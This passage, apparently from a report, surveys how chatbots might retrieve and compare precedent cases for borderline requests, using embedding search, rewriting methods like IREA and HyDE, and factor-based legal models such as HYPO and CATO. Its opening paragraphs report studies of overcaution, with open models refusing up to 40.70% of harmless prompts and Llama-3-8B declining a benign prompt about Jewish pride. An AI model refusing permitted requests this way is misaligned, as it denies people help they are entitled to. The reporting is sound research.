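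Older and smaller models vary widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights on OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and found refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. In a separate test of prompts about demographic groups, a user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B declined to give a response that might seem discriminatory.

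Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless look-alikes had almost no correlation with the rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts (r = −0.03). Airavata-7B, which refused the most harmless prompts, still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the harmful ones. Similarly, a system that treated A as a precedent for every question about a relative's bank account would turn away many carers, and it might still help someone who described the same intrusion in unfamiliar words.

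*Safety for Whom?* (2026) also uses matched prompts as training data. Both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced refusals of harmless prompts close to the boundary, while refusals of harmful prompts stayed high.

### Training on look-alikes

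Developers can respond to this evidence by training search models on the same kind of pair. They call a look-alike marked as irrelevant a hard negative. In the previous section's example, training paired T with B and used A as the only wrong answer, which gave a loss of about 2. If the wrong answer were the request for a limerick, with a similarity of 0 to T, the loss would be about 0.0025 and the model would learn almost nothing from it.

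Training can correct some faults well. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained eight models on documents in which the relevant passage appeared equally often at the beginning, middle and end. This made the models 56% to 87% less sensitive to position and kept their overall search performance competitive. Position bias is easy to correct because a developer knows in advance that position should not matter and can balance the data.

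Negation is harder. Further training on NevIR raised one embedding model's score from 11.1% to 50.1%, but van den Elsen and colleagues found that it also made the model worse at ordinary web search. The model began to return pages about the wrong famous people because it no longer gave enough weight to exact names. Stopping the training earlier avoided much of this damage and lowered the NevIR score by about one percentage point. The improvement did not carry over to ExcluIR, a test with questions such as which flowers other than tulips grow in the Netherlands. Training on both sets worked well on both, which suggests that embedding models learn the kinds of difference they are trained on rather than negation in general.

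Sha and colleagues trained a ranking model on their cited cases and look-alikes. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.97 on small validation groups but 0.14 on the official test, where BM25 scored 0.48. Learning to reject a selected set of look-alikes did not prepare the model for the much larger variety of cases in a real search. Putta and colleagues had more success without selecting look-alikes. Training on claims and their source cases raised the share of relevant cases that one model ranked first from 30% to 54%. But this measures how well the model finds the right case, not whether it can recognise a similar case that contradicts the right one.

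Hard negatives also require someone to decide which look-alikes are irrelevant. A language model can write the examples, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that variety mattered more than quantity. The Washington team's repository would be a good source, because it contains many variations on each seed case and people's ratings of the responses to each. Using every unlabelled case as a negative takes less work but is riskier, because an uncited judgment may be relevant, and a model trained to treat it as irrelevant will miss it in later searches.

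The label also has to apply to a pair of cases, because A is a poor precedent for T but a good one for a request to secretly read a partner's bank statements. Training on many such pairs could teach a model that permission matters, but it would not help with a feature that none of the pairs contained. Not everyone would mark A as irrelevant to T, since people can refuse A for different reasons. A developer who trains on either label therefore builds one side's view into every later search.

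## Relevant precedents that look unrelated

Training a search model to reject case A, where someone secretly looks into their mother's account, does not by itself teach it to find case B, the neighbour's post, for prompt T. B shares so little of T's topic and wording that stored cases about a parent's bank account will probably rank above it, regardless of their verdicts.

A missed match does not appear in the search results. The final answer may not reveal it either, since the system might help with T without any precedent or because of a poor one. Measuring missed matches requires knowing in advance which cases the search should find.

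### The limit on later steps

A relevance judge can only accept a precedent that retrieval has returned. If retrieval returns the relevant case for 60% of prompts, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time when it is there, the case contributes to 54% of decisions (0.6 × 0.9). A perfect judge would raise that to 60%, while keeping the original judge and improving retrieval to 80% would raise it to 72%.

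Missing one case matters less if the store contains several relevant ones. If retrieval has an independent 60% chance of finding each of three cases, it has a 93.6% chance of finding at least one. But the misses are probably not independent, because a prompt with unusual wording is likely to be far from all three.

*Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) tested retrieval of competition mathematics problems. In each of 500 searches of a collection of 117,088 problems, the right result was a problem with the same mathematics in different wording. The collection also contained decoys that kept the wording but changed the mathematics. When the rewording was light, two embedding models placed the right problem in their top ten 97.6% and 95.2% of the time. When it was heavy, those figures fell to 55.4% and 21.0%, and neither model ranked the right problem first in any search. In one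 search, a copy with a reversed inequality had a cosine similarity of 0.860, while the equivalent problem with renamed variables had 0.821 and came fourth.

The researchers then asked three language models to pick the best of the ten results. With heavy rewording and the better embedding model, the right problem was among the ten in 55.4% of searches, and the best of the three models picked it in about 25% of all searches.

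Rashid and Kellis also searched 336 records of household tasks in a simulated home, such as heating an object and putting it away. With the two stronger embedding models, the first result was the right kind of task about 75% of the time. When they counted only records with a different object and a different container, this fell to 11.0% and 8.5%, below the 14.1% expected from picking at random. These low figures overstate the problem, because a record of the same task with the same object often came first and the stricter test counted it as a failure. They still show how strongly shared objects raise a record's rank with these models, which matters when the store has no closer match than B.

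### Larger windows and harder searches

The simplest remedy is to retrieve more results. In the mathematics test with heavy rewording, going from five results to ten raised the better model's success rate from 10.0% to 55.4%, probably because decoys had filled many of the first places. Retrieving more usually helps less when the relevant cases are scattered among thousands of others.

BRIGHT is the best-known test of searches that need reasoning. According to *QReason* (2026), it has 1,384 queries from fields such as economics, psychology, mathematics and coding. In one part, the task is to find solved problems that use the same theorem as a new problem. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) collects scores on nDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant documents in the top ten, and more credit the higher they rank. BM25, which matches words, averages 14.5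 out of 100. ReasonIR-8B and RaDeR, two embedding models trained for searches that need reasoning, average 24.4 and 25.5.

Some of the difficulty comes from BRIGHT's labels. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had experts recheck the passages labeled as right answers to its StackExchange questions, and a nontrivial portion were only weakly related. Their successor benchmark, BRIGHT-Pro, has 739 questions with corrected and additional passages, and also tests language models that search repeatedly. BM25 did poorly in single searches but became competitive when a model wrote follow-up queries, because these used words closer to those in the passages. A chatbot could similarly follow its search for T with one for "acting for someone who cannot manage", though it would take longer to answer.

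In *OBLIQ-Bench*, Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab (2026) argue that the relevant documents in BRIGHT may be hard to recognise but are not systematically hard to retrieve. Their own benchmark is closer to the problem of T and B, because its relevant documents share a pattern that their wording barely expresses. One task is to find mathematics problems from different fields that need the same kind of proof, and another is to find tweets that imply a certain attitude to a war without stating it.

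*OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) presents an embedding model trained for these tasks and compares it with existing methods. The table shows the average share of relevant documents that each method returned.

| Method | Mathematics, top 10 | Mathematics, top 100 | Tweets, top 10 | Tweets, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embedding | 12.1% | 36.4% | 7.1% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.2, searching in several steps | 14.5% | 38.7% | 14.1% | 22.6% |
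| OBLIQ-IR, with a language model reordering the results | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.9% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5.2, ranking a pool that contains every relevant document | 27.6% | 79.0% | 30.9% | 74.5% |

With the Gemini embedding, a window ten times as large returned about three times as many relevant documents, but a relevance judge would have had ten times as many results to read. Most relevant documents were still missing. The mathematics collection has only 3,508 problems, so a window of 100 is nearly 3% of it. Searching in several steps improved the top ten for tweets but found no more relevant tweets in the top 100.

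Abdalla and colleagues trained OBLIQ-IR on queries that a language model wrote about the hidden pattern in each document. They designed this training with the benchmark's tasks in mind, so they do not claim it would work for new kinds of pattern.

The last row shows that GPT-5.2 recognises many relevant documents that the searches fail to return. The result may overstate this ability, because language models also produced most of the relevance labels for these two tasks, and similar models may make the same mistakes. Still, the gap suggests that if the store is small, a language model could read every case instead of relying on retrieval. No case would then be lost before the selection step, but the compute needed for each decision would grow with the size of the store.

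### Recognising an analogy

Embeddings do capture something of a story's plot. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 18 problems based on Gentner's stories. In one, a principal raises his own salary but refuses to raise the teachers', and a teacher burns down his office in revenge. In the true analogy, a captain takes a holiday but denies his crew one, so a sailor blows up the captain's cabin. In the false analogy, an impatient sailor attacks the cabin before the captain announces his holiday.

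Embeddings from BERT, an older language model, placed the original story nearer to the true analogy than to the false one in 14 of the 18 problems (78%). People chose correctly 84.7% of the time. Guessing would give 14 or more right answers only about 1.5% of the time, so the embeddings probably captured some of the causal structure. But the scores for the true and false analogies were close together, and the embeddings did not do worst on the problems that people found hard.

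This test is also easier than searching for a precedent for T. Both stories in the test are about the sailor, so the false analogy has no advantage in characters or setting. In a search for T, A has an advantage over B because it shares most of T's words.

Inani and colleagues also asked language models directly which story was the better analogy. GPT-4o was right 82.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 85.4%. When the models first wrote themselves hints about the stories, their accuracy rose to 88.5% and 91.5%.

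Newer models can handle more candidates. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) gave models one story and 20 others to score, some of which illustrated the same proverb as the first. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a mean average precision of about 0.82, where 1 means every true analogy ranked above every other story. Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters scored only about 0.35 when asked the same way. Cosine similarity scored about 0.32, but McGovern and colleagues computed it from the internal states of Llama models not trained for search.

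Smaller models can also mistake a look-alike for the true analogy when they read the stories together. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined open models with up to 14 billion parameters. When a model chose the wrong story, its internal representation of the original mostly matched the look-alike more closely, word by word, than the true analogy.

*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on the same kind of material, in which systems chose which of two plot summaries was closer to a third in its events, outcome and theme. The best system that read the summaries together was right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the best embedding system. The difference might be larger for ordinary stories, because the organisers kept only items on which two language models had disagreed.

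These tests all supply the candidates. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) note in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that this removes the need for retrieval, which is especially hard when a useful match has little surface likeness to the new situation. Language models thus resemble the people in Gentner's experiments, who could judge analogies well but rarely thought of them unprompted. The competition's winning embedding system suggests a way to narrow this gap. It used a language model to extract each story's course of action, then embedded that description instead of the story.

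### IREA: situations and behaviours

In *IREA*, Han, Yeom and Kim (2026) apply a similar idea to moral judgment. Their system receives a story and retrieves moral rules of thumb that could help a language model judge it. Stories are full of names, events and feelings, while a rule is usually one general sentence, so a story and a relevant rule may share few words.

Before the search, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the story and each rule as a "situation" and a "behaviour". The situation is the set of circumstances that give an action its moral meaning, and the behaviour is the action that the story describes or the rule recommends or forbids. In one example, a long story is reduced to a situation, a friend repeatedly treating you disrespectfully, and a behaviour, avoiding that friend. The matching rule has almost the same situation, and its behaviour is distancing yourself from the friend. The system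 embeds the rewritten texts and retrieves the rules with the highest cosine similarity to the story. A language model then judges the original story using the retrieved rules. The system rewrites the rules in advance, so a new story needs only one extra step, which took about two seconds.

Han and colleagues used 1,466 moral dilemmas from the Scruples data set and 1,818 stories from NormAd, which tests what is acceptable in different cultures. Each story had one correct rule. The table shows how often E5, one of three embedding models they tried, ranked that rule in the top ten.

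| Texts rewritten before the search | Scruples | NormAd |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (plain embedding) | 49.05% | 70.96% |
| Rules only | 47.54% | 78.55% |
| Stories only | 65.28% | 85.97% |
| Both (IREA) | 65.51% | 91.09% |

On Scruples, nearly all of the improvement in the top ten comes from rewriting the stories. This suggests that irrelevant detail was the main obstacle. Prompts to a chatbot often contain such detail too.

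Better retrieval also led to better judgments. The next table shows accuracy on Scruples when a language model received no rule, the top search result, or the correct rule.

| Rule given to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.78% | 70.74% |
| From plain retrieval | 63.78% | 68.55% |
| From IREA | 67.87% | 71.76% |
| Correct rule | 78.99% | 86.15% |

Qwen scored 15 percentage points higher with the correct rule than with a rule from plain retrieval, and IREA closed about 4 points of that gap. GPT-4o-mini, which judged better than Qwen without a rule, did worse with a rule from plain retrieval than with none, so a poorly matched rule can be worse than no rule.

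These figures probably overstate how much retrieval helps. Scruples came without rules, so Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one from each story. Such a rule fits its story unusually well and may imply the verdict. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 2,000 rules drawn from a separate collection of r/AmItheAsshole posts. With the best rule from IREA, Qwen's accuracy was 62.89%. GPT-4o-mini's was 66.37%, which was lower than with no rule. With ten rules, GPT-4o-mini reached 72.03%, only slightly better than with none.

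Retrieving ten rules instead of one raised accuracy on one dataset and lowered it on another. On the original Scruples rules, Qwen's accuracy with IREA rose from 67.87% to 71.90%. On NormAd it fell from 92.85% to 91.03%, even though the correct rule ranked first only 30.31% of the time and was in the top ten 91.09% of the time. Qwen scored only 78.82% with no rule, so some rules other than the correct one must also have been useful. After the first useful rule, the rest apparently distracted the model more than they helped it.

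Han and colleagues did not test IREA on stored cases, which would be harder to rewrite than rules. A rule already specifies which circumstances matter and what to do, but a model rewriting B has to determine that the neighbour's request matters and the post does not.

### HyDE and ReaKase-8B

HyDE (hypothetical document embeddings) rewrites only the query. A language model invents a document of the kind the search should find, and the system looks for real documents near the invented one. For T, the model might invent a case about a son who manages his father's savings under a power of attorney. That would help the system find the case of the father with dementia, but it would not help it find B.

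In Han and colleagues' comparison, HyDE with the E5 embedding model put the correct rule in the top ten 54.09% of the time on Scruples and 79.59% on NormAd. Both results were better than plain embedding but worse than IREA. With LLM2Vec, HyDE reduced the NormAd figure from 86.47% to 70.02%, while IREA raised it slightly, to 88.45%. The comparison may favour IREA a little, because IREA's prompt included three worked examples and HyDE's had none.

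ReaKase-8B (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), built for judgments of the Federal Court of Canada, adds the reasoning behind a decision to the text it embeds. GPT-5 summarises the facts of each case in 50 words. The system then extracts the disputed issues and lists who did what to whom, and GPT-5 explains in 100 words how the facts and issues led to the judgment. An embedding model trained on cited cases turns all of this into one embedding.

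In one example, a man found inadmissible to Canada argued that he had made payments under duress. ReaKase-8B matched his case with another in which duress was the central question, although the outcomes differed. Without the reasoning, the search returned a case under the same section of the immigration act in which the main issue was unfair procedure.

ReaKase-8B's top five results contained 29.5% of the relevant cases in one test collection and 41.0% in another, compared with 25.7% and 34.1% for the embedding model it is based on. But most of this improvement did not depend on the generated reasoning, since a version without the reasoning or the list of relations still found 29.2% and 38.5%.

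As with the searches of Indian judgments, a chatbot could not prepare a new prompt in this way, because the reasoning comes from the final judgment. A prompt also lacks the "issues", the sentences in which the judge cites earlier cases, with the case names removed.

### What rewriting can lose

Every rewriting method discards details, and the decisive feature may be one of them. The background section of a Canadian judgment can run to thousands of words, so a 50-word summary omits nearly all of it. If a model summarised T as "a relative wants to get into an elderly mother's online account", the summary would fit A just as well, because it would omit the one fact that separates them, and the search could not use that fact.

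Han and colleagues describe two such failures. In one story, a man ends a relationship after years of his girlfriend refusing to trust him. The rewritten version kept his request to see a photo on her phone, and the search returned a rule about taking intimate photos of an ex. The other failure involved a rule about consulting a partner before making plans that affect them both. Adding examples about moving city and changing jobs stopped the rule from matching a story about a woman who had secretly arranged her partner's leave for a holiday.

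Some of this damage is avoidable. IREA gives the original story to the model that makes the judgment, so a bad summary can spoil the search but doesn't hide facts from the final decision. A system could also search with both the original prompt and the rewritten one and pool the results. A bad rewrite would then waste places in the window, but it wouldn't remove a case that the plain search had found. The system could also make the model answer fixed questions about every case, such as whether the owner agreed. The model would then be less likely to overlook permission, but somebody has to choose the questions.

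## Matching cases by factors

Since the 1980s, programs for legal argument have compared cases using a fixed set of questions. Courts often treat very different things as alike in relevant ways. In one well-known line of cases, judges saw a scaffold, a lift, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as similar to a car, because each was dangerous without looking it. A search by wording would hardly connect these cases, but they would be easy to connect if every record included whether the object had a hidden danger.

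### HYPO's dimensions

*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, a program that produces arguments for both sides of a trade secret dispute. In such a dispute, the plaintiff accuses the defendant of taking valuable confidential information. The defendant often responds that the plaintiff had not kept the information secret.

HYPO compares cases along dimensions, which are legally important aspects of a case that can favour one side more or less strongly. For each dimension, the program stores the facts that must hold before it applies, the fact that measures it, and the direction in which that measure helps each side. For example, the dimension for disclosure applies if the plaintiff told any outsiders about the secret. The measure is how many outsiders knew, and a higher number weakens the plaintiff's case.

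In one demonstration, Crown Industries, which makes power packs for automatic doors, accuses a competitor of copying a design that Crown had disclosed to a handful of outsiders. For the defendant, HYPO cites *Midland-Ross*, in which the plaintiff lost after disclosing its secret. For Crown, it replies that the *Midland-Ross* plaintiff had told 100 outsiders, and that the plaintiff in *Data General* won despite telling 6,000. For the defendant, it answers that those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's outsiders had not. HYPO then suggests a variation in which Crown's outsiders had also agreed, which would make *Data General* the closest precedent and greatly strengthen Crown's position. The court in the real dispute also relied on *Midland-Ross*.

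HYPO ranks one precedent as closer than another only if the first shares with the new case every dimension that the second shares, and at least one more. A precedent that shares three dimensions is therefore closer than one that shares two only if the three include both of those two. This rule doesn't require the developer to weight the dimensions, but it leaves many pairs of precedents unranked.

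### CATO's factors

CATO, which Vincent Aleven and Ashley developed in the 1990s to teach law students how to argue from cases, uses factors instead of dimensions. A factor is a typical fact pattern that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) lists CATO's 26 factors for trade-secret disputes, 13 for each side. The factors for the plaintiff include that it took security measures and that the defendant bribed an employee. Those for the defendant include that it developed the product independently and that the plaintiff revealed the information in a public forum.

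The absence of a factor does not usually help the other side. For example, a bribe paid by the defendant strengthens the plaintiff's case, but the defendant's case is no stronger just because there was no bribe. Where an absence does matter, CATO has a separate factor for it. "Security measures" favours the plaintiff, for example, and "no security measures" favours the defendant. A case can also have neither factor, for instance if nobody mentioned security.

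CATO arranges the factors in a hierarchy. Each factor is evidence about one or more broader concerns, such as whether the plaintiff tried to keep the information secret, and the concerns bear on the legal issues that decide the case. As *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains, one factor can stand in for another, or cancel it, only if the two share an ancestor in the hierarchy.

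The hierarchy lets the program recognise that two different facts serve the same purpose. Suppose that people approved of helping a woman who held her father's power of attorney, and that a new user has no such document but is his mother's court-appointed guardian. Both factors support the concern "the user has legal authority to act", so the missing document matters little. A person can write this connection into the hierarchy, whereas an embedding model would have to learn it from examples.

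### Distinctions and binding precedents

Two cases can differ in ways that don't weaken the comparison. If people helped one user because the owner had given permission, a second user with permission and a medical emergency has an even better claim to be helped. A difference is a distinction only if it makes the new case weaker for the side that won the earlier one.

For a precedent c and a new case n, let W(c) and W(n) be their factors that favour the side that won c, and L(c) and L(n) their factors that favour the side that lost. The distinctions are

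D(c, n) = [W(c) − W(n)] ∪ [L(n) − L(c)]

The first bracket contains strengths of the winning side that the new case lacks. The second contains points for the losing side that appear only in the new case.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the definition with a company that lost a trade-secret claim because it had no security measures. In a new dispute, another company also has no security measures and has waived its employees' confidentiality agreement, but the employee it is suing knew the information was confidential. The employee's knowledge is a distinction because it favours the plaintiff and was absent from the earlier case. The waiver is not, because it favours the defendant, the side that won the earlier case.

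If there are no distinctions, the new case is at least as strong for the winning side as the precedent was. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning. The philosopher John Horty used it to define when a precedent binds, meaning that it forces a particular decision. In his "result model", a precedent binds if the new case has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent, and has no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked. Prakken proved in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that this model forces a decision exactly when some stored case with that verdict has no distinctions from the new case.

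### The dementia prompt in factors

For prompt T, about the mother with dementia, the two sides would be "help" and "refuse". A developer might choose four factors, two for each side.

| Case | Verdict | Factors for helping | Factors for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, mother with dementia | to be decided | authorised by owner; owner cannot act | large loss possible |
| A, secret look into a mother's account | refuse | none | hidden from owner; large loss possible |
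| B, neighbour's post | help | authorised by owner; owner cannot act | none |

T and A share one of the four factors that appear in either case, an overlap of 1/4. T and B share two of three, an overlap of 2/3. B is therefore closer to T than A is, the reverse of the ranking by wording, because the list of factors does not include mothers or bank accounts.

T differs from A in three ways. It lacks A's secrecy, which favoured refusing, and it has two reasons to help that A lacked. T differs from B only in the large loss that misuse of a bank account could cause. B is the better precedent by either count, but it does not bind, because someone could approve of helping with the post and still think a life's savings call for more caution.

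In another stored case, people judged that the chatbot should help with this request: "My brother finds finance boring and asked me to run his share portfolio. How do I log in for him?" Its factors are "authorised by owner" and "large loss possible". It shares two factors out of three with T, the same overlap as B, but it has no distinctions and therefore binds. People approved of helping even though the brother could manage by himself, so the reasons for helping someone whose mother cannot manage are at least as strong. Overlap does not distinguish the brother's case from B because it ignores which side each unshared factor favours.

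Without the brother's case, the system would have to choose between A and B, and the theory gives less guidance than the counts suggest. HYPO's ordering does not rank them, because the factor that A shares with T is not among the two that B shares. Comparing their sets of distinctions doesn't rank them either. Prakken proved that when two precedents have opposite verdicts and both differ from the new case, neither set of distinctions can contain the other. A developer who prefers B because it has one distinction rather than three must assume that the distinctions have roughly equal weight, which seems reasonable here, though a single distinction can outweigh three others.

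A developer can still compare the remaining distinctions. In the version of CATO's hierarchy that Zhang and colleagues use, an advocate can emphasise a distinction if it supports a concern that no factor in the other case supports, and can downplay it if a different factor in the other case supports the same concern. A distinction is significant if an advocate can emphasise it but not downplay it. If "large loss possible" falls under a concern about risk to the owner, it is significant, because nothing in the neighbour's request suggested such a risk.

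Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Precedential Constraint*, argue that lawyers should compare cases one issue at a time instead of as wholes. B could then settle whether the user in T has the owner's permission, leaving open only whether the possible loss calls for safeguards. This seems closer to how a thoughtful person would use B, and it makes partial precedents useful when the store rarely contains a perfect match.

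### Reasons, amounts and conflicting verdicts

Under the result model, every factor for the winning side is assumed to have been needed for the verdict. In Horty's other model, the "reason model", the people who decide a case can say which of those factors were sufficient. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) develop the reason model in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*. Under it, a new decision must be consistent with how earlier ones balanced the reasons.

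The stored case of the father with dementia has the same three factors as T and the verdict "help". In the result model, it binds only when the owner has given permission and cannot act. If the people who judged it said that permission alone outweighed the possible loss, it would also bind in the case of the bored brother. Recording reasons therefore makes each stored case apply more widely, which matters when verdicts are hard to collect.

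Some features vary by degree and don't fit a yes-or-no factor. A loss can be larger or smaller, and a parent's claim to read a child's messages weakens as the child gets older. Prakken shows how precedents can also bind along such dimensions, using a dispute over whether someone who moved abroad still counts as resident at home for tax. Suppose a court ruled that a man's residence had changed after he spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of his income there. A second man spends 24 months abroad and earns 75% there. In the result model, the ruling does not bind the second case, because the stay is shorter. If the court had also said that 12 months and 60% would be enough, the ruling would bind.

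For this model, a developer needs to know only which side a change in each factor favours, not the exact age at which a child's privacy begins to outweigh a parent's worry. If people refused to help read a 15-year-old's messages, that precedent also requires refusal for a 16-year-old in otherwise identical circumstances, but it doesn't settle the case of a 12-year-old.

Verdicts from many people will sometimes conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two precedents in which the plaintiff with the weaker case won and the one with the stronger case lost. These may then require opposite verdicts in a third case. The same would happen to T if people had approved of helping with the brother's portfolio but disapproved of helping in a case with T's three factors. A program can find every such conflict before any user asks a question, whereas there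 is no equivalent check for cosine similarity. A conflict means that either one of the verdicts is a mistake or people noticed something that the list of factors omits, and a developer would want to know which.

### Programs that matched ethics cases

Bruce McLaren and Ashley applied this kind of comparison to ethics in the 1990s with Truth-Teller, a program that compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth. People encoded each story by hand, recording who was involved, how they were related, what the decision-maker could do and the reasons for and against each option. The program then matched the reasons and wrote a short text on the morally relevant similarities and differences. Five professional ethicists graded its comparisons as they would short answers from undergraduates and judged it moderately successful. Users supplied both cases, so the test measured how well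 Truth-Teller selected relevant similarities and differences, not how well it could retrieve a precedent.

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, did search a store of cases. These were published decisions by the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, on matters such as whether an engineer must report a safety problem to the authorities. People rewrote the facts of each case as a chronological list of standard statements. Much like MAC/FAC, SIROCCO worked in two stages. It first found cases that shared many statements with the new one, then compared the best candidates more closely by the order of events and the people involved. It listed earlier cases and provisions of the engineers' code that might bear on the new case, and was designed to leave the verdict to people. When McLaren compared SIROCCO's lists with the board's own citations, they came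 significantly closer than the results of a full-text search did.

SIROCCO succeeded partly because it learned from how the board had applied its principles. A principle such as holding public safety paramount is too abstract to match against a list of facts, but the board's rulings show which facts made it apply. Few case stores for chatbots explain each verdict in that much detail.

MoralDM, a program that Morteza Dehghani, Kenneth Forbus and colleagues presented in 2008, was built to reproduce people's choices in moral dilemmas, including cases in which someone could save several lives by sacrificing fewer. A language system translated simplified English versions of the dilemmas into logical notation, which reduced encoding by hand. The program then applied general rules, including one for "sacred values", which people refuse to trade for other benefits. It also used structure mapping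 to compare the new dilemma with solved ones and carry over the decision. MoralDM reproduced results from several psychological experiments, and its analogies became more accurate as it accumulated solved cases. But the dilemmas were few and very similar in form, and the researchers counted an answer as right if most participants had given it.

In 2006, Marcello Guarini tested whether a neural network could judge cases without any stated principles. Each case involved killing or letting die and specified the person acting, the person affected, the act, and a motive or consequence, as in "Jill killed Jack in self-defence." After training on a small set of cases labelled permissible or impermissible, the network classified most new ones correctly. But when a person's initial verdicts on two cases that differ in one feature conflict, they have to decide which verdict to revise. Guarini argued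 that this seems to require more general beliefs about what the feature contributes, so he did not conclude that principles are unnecessary.

Like the models trained on cases, Guarini's network gives no precedent for its verdicts. The other three programs could show the user the cases they compared, but they depended on descriptions that already omitted most irrelevant details. For example, someone who writes "authorised by owner" for both a power of attorney and a neighbour's request has found the similarity between T and B before the program compares them.

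### Language models and significant distinctions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models can follow CATO's method of comparing cases. They generated pairs of cases with four factors each and wrote an ordinary program to work out the correct answers. In three tasks of 253 items each, the models had to list all distinctions, judge whether an advocate could emphasise or downplay a given distinction, and list all significant distinctions. The table shows how often each model's whole answer was correct.

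| Model | All distinctions | Role of one distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30.04% | 0% |

The first task only requires comparing two lists, while the others require following strong and weak links through the hierarchy. A factor with only a weak link to a concern does not support it if an opposing factor in the same case has a strong link to that concern. In one error, gpt-oss-120b classified a distinction as significant because it missed a second route through the hierarchy, by which the precedent already supported the same legal issue.

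The low scores in the last column partly reflect strict marking, since one wrong factor makes the whole list wrong. A model that judges each of four distinctions correctly 78.66% of the time would get all four right about 38% of the time if its errors were independent, which is close to Qwen3's score. But strict marking alone cannot explain GPT-5's score. With four factors in each case there can be at most eight distinctions, and at 92.09% accuracy GPT-5 should still have got all eight right about 52% of the time, more than twice its actual score. Either it made more mistakes when it had to identify several distinctions at once, or the items for the last task were harder, since the researchers generated separate items for each task.

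The researchers also report that models reasoned longer when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, used slightly fewer tokens for wrong answers than for right ones on both of the harder tasks. Models probably reasoned longer because the items were harder, and Qwen3 did far better with reasoning than without it.

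All six models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 can do. A developer may not need a language model for this work. The program that produced the correct answers needed only the factors and the hierarchy, and it applied the definitions without error. It could also compare a new prompt with every case in a large store almost instantly, so it would not miss B. But it cannot read the prompt and determine which factors are present.

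### Reading factors from text

The models in that experiment received labels such as "no security measures", so they did not have to find the factors in a story. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) examined whether three small open models, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, represent these factors internally when they read a description in ordinary English. Language models wrote and checked 6,992 short passages that each expressed one of CATO's factors, and 901 that expressed none. A human check of 220 passages confirmed 98.6% of the labels.

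For each factor, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers as it processes a passage. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a passage with the factor higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. On new passages, the best probe for each factor in each model had an AUC between 0.998 and 1.

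The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's internal numbers into many thousands of candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. A single well-chosen feature had an average AUC of about 0.95, while five random ones had between 0.53 and 0.58. If these features proved reliable, a developer could use them to check whether a model had represented a fact such as the owner's permission.

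However, a classifier that only counted words and pairs of adjacent words also separated the test passages almost perfectly. Two of the four sample passages for "no security measures" contain the same sentence about a shared drive without access controls, so a program could recognise the factor from that wording alone. The experiment shows that the models contain the information, but not that they represent the legal idea apart from its usual wording.

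One result suggests that the models may sometimes blur a relevant difference. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single indicator both that someone could reverse-engineer a product and that the defendant had actually done so. Both factors concern reverse engineering, but the possibility of it and the act can deserve very different verdicts. Zhang and Ashley propose harder tests in which the wording stays similar but the legal facts change, for instance because someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures. A test for chatbot prompts should also change the wording while keeping the relevant fact the same, to check whether a model finds the same permission in "gave me power of attorney" and "asked me to open his post".

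Extraction has to be very accurate because the later steps use its output without checking it. If a model judges each of 26 factors correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 26 right for only about 26% of prompts. At 99% accuracy, the figure is about 77%. A single error can change whether a precedent binds. If the model overlooks the possible loss in T, B can no longer be distinguished from T and appears to force the decision to help. A system could ask the user about any factor whose presence would change the result. Such factors are easier to identify with a list of factors than with an embedding.

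### Limits of a fixed list

Even perfect extraction finds only the factors on the list. Suppose T had one more sentence: "I need to move her money before Friday's court hearing." Most people would want to know more before helping, but none of the four factors covers this, so the brother's case still binds and the system helps. A judge could treat the added fact as a new reason to distinguish the precedent, but a program with a fixed list cannot do so unless a person or a language model also looks for relevant facts outside the list.

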